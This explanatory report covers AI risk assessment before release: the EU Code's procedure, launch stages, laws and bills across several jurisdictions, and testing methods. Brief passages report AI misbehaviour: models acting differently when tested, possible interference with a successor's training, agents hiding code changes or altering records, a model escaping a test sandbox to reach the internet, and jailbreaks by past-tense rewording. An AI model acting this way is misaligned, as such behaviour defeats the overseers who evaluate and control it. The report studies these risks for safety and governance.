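# Risk assessment before an AI release: what is required, how it is done, and what it does to release dates and competition

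## What a pre-release risk assessment is and why it is expected

A pre-release risk assessment is the work an AI developer does before releasing a model or product to find out what harm it could cause and judge whether that risk is acceptable. Release here means making the model or product available outside the company; EU law uses the term "placing on the market". Most of the rules and debate concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability, but a small firm whose app runs on someone else's model faces the same kind of work.

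The EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, publicly sets out the procedure in detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe four steps for companies that sign. The company first identifies the large-scale risks that could stem from its model. It then analyses each risk, using tests of the model and other evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Next, it compares the result with its acceptance criteria, which are set in advance and define the level of risk or capability that permits release, and leaves a safety margin for error. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards, such as filters or limits on who gets access, and repeats the process from the first step. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown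 University, explains that setting the criteria early prevents a company from loosening them as a launch approaches. However, the procedure is less effective at preventing criteria that are lax from the start, because the company chooses them itself.

Ordinary quality testing checks that a product does what its makers intended, for example that its answers are right, its code runs and the app stays up. A model can pass these tests and still be dangerous, sometimes because of the same skills that helped it pass. A coding assistant that is good at finding software flaws, for instance, can also help an intruder. Risk assessors therefore look at what a hostile user could get out of the model, and at harm to people who never use it. They commonly use red-teaming, in which people or automated systems play the attacker. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns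 that a risk isn't necessarily low because a red team failed to find it, since such teams often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

Monitoring after release can observe what users do, which assessors before release have to predict. Samwald and colleagues list monitoring methods that include user feedback, incident forms, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Under the Code, the results feed into the assessment and can require the company to repeat the full procedure. But monitoring starts only when people are already exposed to the risks, so some of what it detects will be harm that has already happened.

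### The stages of a launch

A frontier model goes through several stages before public release, and assessments done at later stages can change fewer things.

Training comes first, starting with pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers can still choose at this point to keep material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples can work ten times better than later defences at protecting against people who try to retrain a model for harmful ends. In post-training, developers refine the model for its purpose and teach it, among other things, to refuse certain requests. They usually alternate between training and testing at this stage, so a bad result is fairly easy to act on. Under the Code, signatories run lighter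 tests throughout, at trigger points they define in advance by, for example, elapsed time or computing used.

Then the developer's own staff and systems begin to use the model, sometimes for months before its release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic began internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. For GPT-5, the known figure is the three weeks that METR, an outside testing organisation, had with the model before its launch. OpenAI may have used it internally for longer.

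Some of the risk therefore arises before release. A model in internal use may have access to the company's code, training infrastructure and safety tests, and staff may work with versions that lack the usual safeguards. An employee could misuse or steal such a model, or the model could interfere with the training of its successor. An assessment that starts two weeks before launch is too late to address these risks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues add in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, which reveal little about how the developer uses and governs the model in-house.

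Formal testing overlaps with internal use and continues until the launch decision. At this stage the developer is unlikely to repeat pre-training to fix a fault, but it can add safeguards, cut features, limit access, delay the release or withhold the model. Many developers then give trusted partner organisations access before the general public. Samwald and colleagues count this kind of staged release as a safeguard, with the company starting with vetted users and widening access as monitoring results come in. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to widen access beyond them.

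After general release, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten a filter for all users at once or withdraw the model. It can do neither with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places part of the analysis before development begins, because it treats the choice of training data, the scale of the model and the investment in safety training as decisions that nobody can revise once the weights are public.

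### A model and a product built on it

A risk assessment may cover a model or a product, and the two raise different risks. GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a product (an "AI system" in EU terms) that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The safety chapter of the Code applies only to models, but its drafters want assessors to consider the software that will surround the model, as far as they can foresee it, because that software can strengthen or defeat a safeguard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes standalone models, applications and services among the things a developer may release.

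An invented example shows how the work divides. A company builds a companion chatbot for teenagers on a general model rented from a frontier developer. It gives the chatbot a name and a warm manner, lets it remember past conversations, and adds an age check.

| Risk | Can the model's developer see it before release? | Can the chatbot company see it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a weapon or a cyberattack | Yes, including in versions without safeguards | Partly, through the access it rents |
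| Unsafe medical advice in a warm, agreeable tone | Partly; this persona does not exist yet | Yes, if it tests the finished chatbot |
| Children who get past the age check | No | Yes |
| Emotional dependence after months of use | No | Hardly; a short trial gives only early signs |

Some research supports the second row, though it did not involve teenagers. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models, after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) to sound warm or empathetic, became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models. A chatbot company that relied on the original developer's report, or reran the same benchmarks on its own version, could easily miss the change.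 To detect it, the company would have to test the version teenagers will use with the questions they ask.

In turn, the chatbot company has to trust the model's developer about what the model would do if a clever user got round its refusals. The company usually cannot see the training data or access a version without safeguards, so it cannot easily check for itself.

### Why assess before release, and why that may not be enough

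The simplest reason to look for harms early is that some cannot be undone. If a model gave a novice the missing help to make a biological weapon, a good monitoring system could at best record that it had happened. Developers have already acted on this reasoning. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

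Releasing a model with open weights is irreversible. Hosting sites can take the model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still run it, share it and remove its safeguards. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it.

There is also an economic argument for assessment, which is that a harmful release often hurts people who are neither the developer nor its customers. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the harm falls on that person and does not appear in the developer's accounts. A developer that considers only its own costs will test less than society would want, and it may fear losing customers to a less careful rival while it tests. The harm can also spread widely, because a small number of models now underlie products in healthcare, finance and education. A fault in one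 model can affect all of those products at once, and repairing it then disrupts everyone who relies on the model.

However, many risks appear only in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Users also try things that testers do not think of. For example, researchers got past one kind of safety training by rewording harmful requests in the past tense. Tests may also be getting less informative, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each.

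This is a strong objection to treating a passed assessment as proof of safety, but a much weaker one to assessing at all. For a harm that builds slowly and spreads across many users, such as teenagers' dependence on a chatbot, good evidence will probably come from use, so it makes sense to put much of the effort there. For help with a weapon, waiting for evidence from use means waiting until the harm has happened. Staged release, in which a few vetted users get access before others, partly solves this problem because the developer learns from real use while few people can do harm. It suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, where a single leak from the first group would make the model available to anyone.

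### How the expectation formed

GPT-2, an open-weight language model, was an early and much-discussed trial of staged release. OpenAI presented the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), but withheld it for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The company instead published a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August, while partners in AI and security research studied the ones still held back. OpenAI called the approach an experiment and conceded that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model.

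OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next smaller model, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release it. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but that could be because the model was harmless or because the release was careful, so the episode doesn't show whether the delay was justified. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual approach in MIT Technology Review but doubted that it had warranted "all the fanfare".

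Governments took up the idea four years later. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first commitment listed in EPIC's summary, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), is internal and external security testing before release. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the commitments about particular systems covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time. In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which directed companies to share the results of red-team safety tests with the federal government, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*.

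The next step was an international summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish safety frameworks. These are standing documents in which a developer sets out its risks, acceptance criteria and safeguards. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) records their strongest pledge, which was to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The follow-through was uneven. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies by December 2025, and finds conditions for halting a deployment in nine of them. Cohere, which had signed at Seoul, is one of the three companies whose policies lack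 such conditions.

President Trump had already revoked the American order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the White House formally notified Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The companies' own pledges remained in place. In 2026, after models such as Mythos appeared, the US government returned to the issue through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. According to the CHRO Association, CAISI agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before deployment, and updated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

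## Finding which rules apply to a release

The testing agreements with CAISI are voluntary, but several laws now require developers to assess risks, and more than one can apply to the same release. To find which apply, a developer needs four facts: what kind of developer it is, whether it is releasing a model or a product, where people will be able to use it, and whether the release is new or an update. It can then look up what it must do, by when, which authority it must inform, and the penalty for a breach.

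The kind of developer matters most for frontier models. Legislators usually measure a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. California, New York and South Korea set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The two American states use revenue only to identify the "large frontier developers" that have the heaviest duties, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. A start-up that trains a model above the compute threshold but has little revenue is still a frontier developer in both states, with fewer duties.

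A company has one set of rules to follow for the models it trains and another for the products it offers. OpenAI does both, so it has to check both sets. Which rules apply depends more on where the users are than on where the company has its head office. The AI Act covers a model offered in the EU wherever its developer is based, and China's rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China.

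Suppose the company behind the invented companion chatbot for teenagers rents its model from a frontier developer and wants to launch in Ireland. The duties for frontier models fall on the developer that trained the model. The chatbot company almost certainly needs a data protection impact assessment, because it will store children's private conversations. If it later adds a voice feature that infers a teenager's mood from tone of voice, the AI Act may class the product as an emotion recognition system, which is a high-risk use with much heavier duties.

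The table lists the main rules. Legislators have amended several of them since 2025, so a developer should confirm deadlines and penalties in the current text of each law.

| Rule | Who or what it covers | Duty and deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Assessment, publication or safe result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Test the model and reduce its risks; Code signatories finish the assessment before release | EU AI Office | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher | Assessment; Code signatories also need a result that meets their own criteria |
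| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a report by the day of release; large developers also publish a safety framework | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Publication, including assessment summaries from large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Much the same as California | Much the same, from 1 January 2027 | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Publication |
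| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, since January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, after a grace period | Assessment |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Products for listed uses, such as hiring, or built into regulated goods | Complete a conformity assessment before release, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Market authorities on request; an EU database | €15 million or 3% of world turnover | Assessment and acceptable remaining risk; some publication |
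| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Uses of personal data likely to pose a high risk to people | Complete an impact assessment before the processing starts | Data protection authority, if the risk stays high | €10 million or 2% of world turnover | Assessment |
| China, generative AI measures | Public services able to influence opinion | Complete a security assessment and filing before public launch | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service | Assessment and a passing result |
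| US Executive Order 14409 | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | Optional government access, for up to 30 days before trusted partners | Federal agencies | None | None |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Set up controls and audits; hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Each company's board | None | Audit of controls |

### Frontier models

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, including by simulated attack, to assess and reduce its risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the compute threshold or will cross it, so the notice can be due during training, months before release.

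Most large Western developers use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list. Article 55 still applies to them if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, but they have to prove compliance another way, which the Commission expects to involve more paperwork and less legal certainty.

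These obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model or have it recalled from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but there is no such grace period for a model released now.

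Signatories must also confirm their safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it, and a Model Report before release. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable under their own criteria. The AI Office does not have to approve the release, so a developer can submit its report and launch without waiting for a reply. Under the Code, signatories are expected to publish summaries of the framework and report only where doing so would help to reduce risk.

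California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires frontier developers to publish information. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework. In its transparency report, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Frontier developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

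Under SB 53, a large developer could find that a model poses a high risk and still release it, provided that it published a summary of the risk and its own framework allowed the release. It would break the law if it departed from the framework or made a materially false statement about the risk. The penalty is small for companies of this size. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue would face a maximum of 0.2% of revenue for one violation, while the EU can fine the same company about 3%.

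New York's legislature originally went further with its RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That comes close to requiring a safe result. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and those amendments removed the ban on unsafe releases. The amended act mostly imposes a duty to publish, with a tighter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It applies from 1 January 2027, so it does not cover a model released in December 2026 at the time of release. Other states may follow. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 with the two acts among recent and pending state laws.

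The definition of catastrophic risk also narrows what developers in these states have to assess. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that under both laws the deaths, injuries or property damage must arise from a "single incident". An attack on a power grid would qualify if it did enough harm, but thousands of separate frauds probably would not, even if the total loss were larger. Emotional dependence that builds up in many teenagers over months probably would not qualify either.

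South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The developer of a model above the compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The developer does not have to publish the assessment or get the ministry's approval before a release. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a large foreign developer, an order from the ministry to correct a fault probably matters more than the fine.

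### Products

The AI Act classifies a product as high-risk based on its use, regardless of the size of its model. The listed uses include hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and border control. AI used as a safety component in regulated goods such as medical devices is also high-risk. Before release, the provider must set up a risk management system, test the product, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the law's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this check itself. It must also judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it usually registers the product in a largely public EU database.

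Most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them in its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated goods. The delay does not affect Article 55. A hiring tool can therefore go on sale in the EU today without a conformity assessment, although the developer of the frontier model inside it already has to comply with Article 55.

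Data protection law has no such delay. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before an organisation starts processing personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people. The organisation describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, assesses the risks and sets out its safeguards. It can normally keep the assessment private. But if the risk remains high despite the safeguards, it must consult the data protection authority before processing starts. The authority has eight weeks to respond, can add six more, and can pause the deadline while it waits for information. A team that learns of this requirement shortly before launch could face a delay of more than three months.

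China has the strictest procedure before public launch. Under measures in force since August 2023, the provider of a generative AI service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, which in practice decides whether the service can open to the public. Under the technical standard that regulators use, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content, so passing is little evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A company whose app runs on a model that has already completed this process usually goes through a simpler registration. The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

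### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The United States has no comparable federal law, but it has a voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The designation covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

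The order then provides for a framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies, give the government early access to the model, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will receive it next. Because the test is classified, a developer may not know what the threshold is until it asks.

An earlier draft of the order set a 90-day review window. The signed version cut this to "up to 30 days", so a developer that gave the government a week would still comply. The window comes before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many reports describe it differently. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* refers to government previews before models "are released to the public", and Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*,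 uses almost the same words.

The difference can be months. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to cybersecurity partners on 1 April and to the public on 1 June. Under the order, government access could begin on 2 March. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, access would begin on 2 May, a month after the partners received the model. If the developer never planned a public release, as with Mythos Preview, the government would get no early access under this second reading.

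The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use this section to make a developer wait for permission. The government keeps its powers under other laws, and in June it placed export restrictions on an Anthropic model. It later lifted them without explaining why, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*.

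The details were left to a framework due within 60 days, by 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. The testing metrics were also secret, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News returned to the story on 10 September. By then the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, covered in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

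Three unnamed people familiar with the policy told Politico that it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The order itself contains no such exemption, since it covers models according to their cyber capabilities. According to the article, open models do not yet match the best American ones, which may be why they would be exempt. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is public, so an early check would be especially useful if one did reach the threshold. The exemption also affects competition between developers. Until the government publishes the framework, a developer has to ask the agencies whether it applies to a particular model.

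### The White House Accord and its first deadline

The companies made a broader set of promises on 29 September 2026, when leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

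1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In Mascellino's account, none of the four layers makes a release depend on the auditor's verdict. A company could comply with the accord, receive a critical audit and still launch on schedule, although its board would have a written warning on file.

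The first deadline came on 3 December from a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that frontier developers have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

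### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would replace these promises with law, but none had passed by early December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, allow the government to block dangerous ones, and let states keep stronger laws. The bills differ in who does the testing and whether a developer needs permission to release a model.

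The FRONTIER Act would add the least. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, has since put forward a revised version, which relies on private bodies called independent verification organisations to assess developers and contains no binding federal safety standards.

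The July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how such a system could work. It sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over three years:

- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows it.
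- A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. A licensed verification organisation would also judge whether its risk controls were adequate.

Controls would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one. The text lets the regulator raise the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers need less computing to reach a given level of ability, so increasingly capable models could fall below the threshold.

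The July version also allowed emergency orders against models that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts the penalty at up to $10 million per violation per day. It describes these orders as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which would have ruled out improvised action under other laws. The July bill would also have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic risk, but the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

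Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing regime in which developers of advanced models need approval before release. Executive Order 14409 disclaims this kind of requirement, but Hashim and colleagues argue that the Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Like the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act relies on independent organisations for the testing.

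The proposed SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release, which no current American law requires. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the bill on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority".

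Maloy is a Republican, which makes SAFE the only one of the three with support from both parties. Its main weakness is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months, though the emergency powers would start almost at once. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the main testing rules would not apply to developers until July 2028.

A duty to pass a test before release also depends on the tester's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that, under a proposal to make CAISI the gatekeeper, the agency would need enough staff and tools to test every frontier release. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. That favours SAFE's design over the other two, provided that Congress funds the evaluators.

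### When an update counts as a new release

Developers keep changing models after release, and most changes do not require a full new assessment. The laws differ on which changes do, and a new version number is rarely enough to tell.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory to the EU Code repeats the full process if the conditions on which it judged the risk acceptable, including its safety margin, no longer hold. It also does so if the way the model is used or built into products has changed substantially, or is about to. A developer can therefore trigger a new assessment without retraining the model, for example by letting a chat model run programs on users' computers. A new assessment is also triggered if outsiders find a reliable way around a safeguard on which the original judgement depended, because that judgement no longer holds.

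Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning a chatbot to sound warm uses a tiny fraction of that, so the companion chatbot company stays outside Article 55, even though its changes could make the medical advice worse. When a developer trains its own model further, the guidelines generally treat that training as part of the same model's life, and the developer's duties continue throughout.

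California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model but does not define the phrase, so the developer judges first whether a change qualifies. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are a new fine-tuning option, a new feature and the release of the model's weights. The definition is partly circular, because a developer must know whether a change requires an assessment before it can tell whether the change is a substantial modification. The bill would have given the regulator 180 days to write clearer criteria.

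Once the EU's rules for high-risk products apply, a substantial modification to such a product will require a new conformity assessment. A company that gives an existing product a new high-risk purpose, such as using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, takes on the provider's duties. Under the GDPR, an organisation has to review its impact assessment when the risk from the data processing changes.

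A developer can prepare for these tests by listing, in each assessment, the conditions its conclusion depends on: what the model can do, which tools it can use, who has access and which safeguards are in place. The team responsible for an update can then check it against that list before release. If a condition no longer holds, the team should assume that it needs at least a partial reassessment, and find out whether the law also requires a new report or filing.

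## Choosing the risks and testing the model

Once a developer knows which rules apply, it has to decide which harms to look for and how to test for them. This work makes up the first two steps of the EU Code's procedure, identification and analysis. The team lists the risks, writes scenarios for each one, gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how each harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The steps overlap, because the team may need to write a new scenario after a surprising test result. A company without its own process can start from the template framework that METR (2025) wrote to fit the Code, though METR warns that the template does not necessarily reflect its view of an ideal framework.

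### Listing the risks

Every signatory has to assess four risks, whatever its model is for. Samwald and colleagues define them roughly as follows:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model helps someone cause an attack or accident, for example by putting a weapon within reach of less skilled people.
2. Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
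3. Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
4. Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The signatory then has to look for other risks in five broad areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. A risk found this way counts as systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The signatory makes that judgement itself, so it has some room to leave an awkward risk off the list.

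To list the risks, a team can ask what the model can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to. Access is easy to overlook, but the same model poses different risks with and without a web browser, a payment account or ten million users.

Some large developers had no published process for this by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares eight companies with the Code's requirement. It names a safety framework for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but not for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

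### Everyday harms need their own list

Many problems with ordinary AI products can occur even with a small, old model, which can promise a refund that the company does not offer, reveal a customer's address or rank job applicants unfairly. A developer could follow the Code carefully and never test for any of these, so whoever builds the product needs a second list of risks. The best way to start that list is to consider who will use the product, what they will ask it, what it can do on their behalf and who else it could affect.

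For the invented companion chatbot for teenagers, part of that list might look like this:

| Harm | Test before release | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement of self-harm | Long conversations written with clinicians, using the finished persona | Users who approach the subject gradually over weeks |
| Sexual role-play with a minor | Repeated attempts to steer an innocent story | Slang and wording that testers do not know |
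| One user's memories shown to another | Secrets planted in one test account, then requested from a second | Faults that appear only under heavy traffic |
| Worse safety advice in some languages | The same questions in every language on offer | Dialects that nobody on the team speaks |

None of these tests needs a frontier laboratory, but the team does need people who know teenagers.

### Scenarios and outside information

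"Cyber offence" is too broad to test. A scenario narrows it by describing who uses the model, what steps they take and what happens as a result. For example, a criminal gang with two competent programmers might use the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software, break in and lock the records. A tester can work out from that description which tasks to set, which tools to provide and how much skill to assume. Under the Code, the developer decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, but a scenario with only unskilled attackers will lead to easy tests.

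Loss of control is the hardest of the four risks to turn into scenarios. In case studies from July 2026, Anthropic looked for specific acts that evaluators could measure, such as an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) altering records, hiding a change to code, mislabelling a transcript or coaching a person to act for it. These acts are much less severe than the catastrophe people fear, but a model that often hides changes to code is poorly suited to unsupervised work.

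Outside information helps the team choose realistic scenarios. The Code suggests literature reviews, incident databases, interviews with experts and the public, and comparisons with models already on the market. Records of actual misuse are especially useful. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and argues that the main danger is attackers working faster and more widely at every stage of an attack, rather than AI-written exploits alone. A team that accepted this would test the whole attack as well as the search for flaws. But the report covers only activity that Anthropic detected on its own service, so it probably misses the most careful attackers. The public AI Incident Database includes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview got out of a restricted test environment, reached the internet and messaged a researcher. A team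 testing a similar model would want a scenario for that too.

### Kinds of test

Question sets are the least expensive tests to run. Testers put fixed questions to the model, often with automatic marking, and can repeat them on every new version. These tests mostly measure knowledge, and a model that can answer questions about a procedure may still be unable to guide someone through it. The questions can also leak into training data, in which case the test measures memorization.

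Long tasks, in which the tester gives the model tools and a goal and lets it work for hours, come closer to real use. In cybersecurity, the usual long task is a "capture the flag" exercise, where the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began using such tests in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges, and later added CyberGym and ExploitBench, which measure whether a model can find new vulnerabilities.

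In expert red-teaming, a specialist such as a virologist or a penetration tester probes the model freely and follows up anything suspicious. The Code requires some open-ended testing of this sort, because a fixed test can only reveal problems its writer thought to look for. The results are hard to repeat and depend heavily on who the experts are.

A novice uplift study measures how much more novices can do with the model than without it. Researchers randomly assign novices to two groups and give both the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one. One group can use the model, while the other has only ordinary resources such as a search engine. If 30% of the first group succeed and 20% of the second, the uplift is 10 percentage points. These studies provide the most direct evidence on whether a model helps novices, but they are slow and expensive, and a small one can easily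 miss a real effect.

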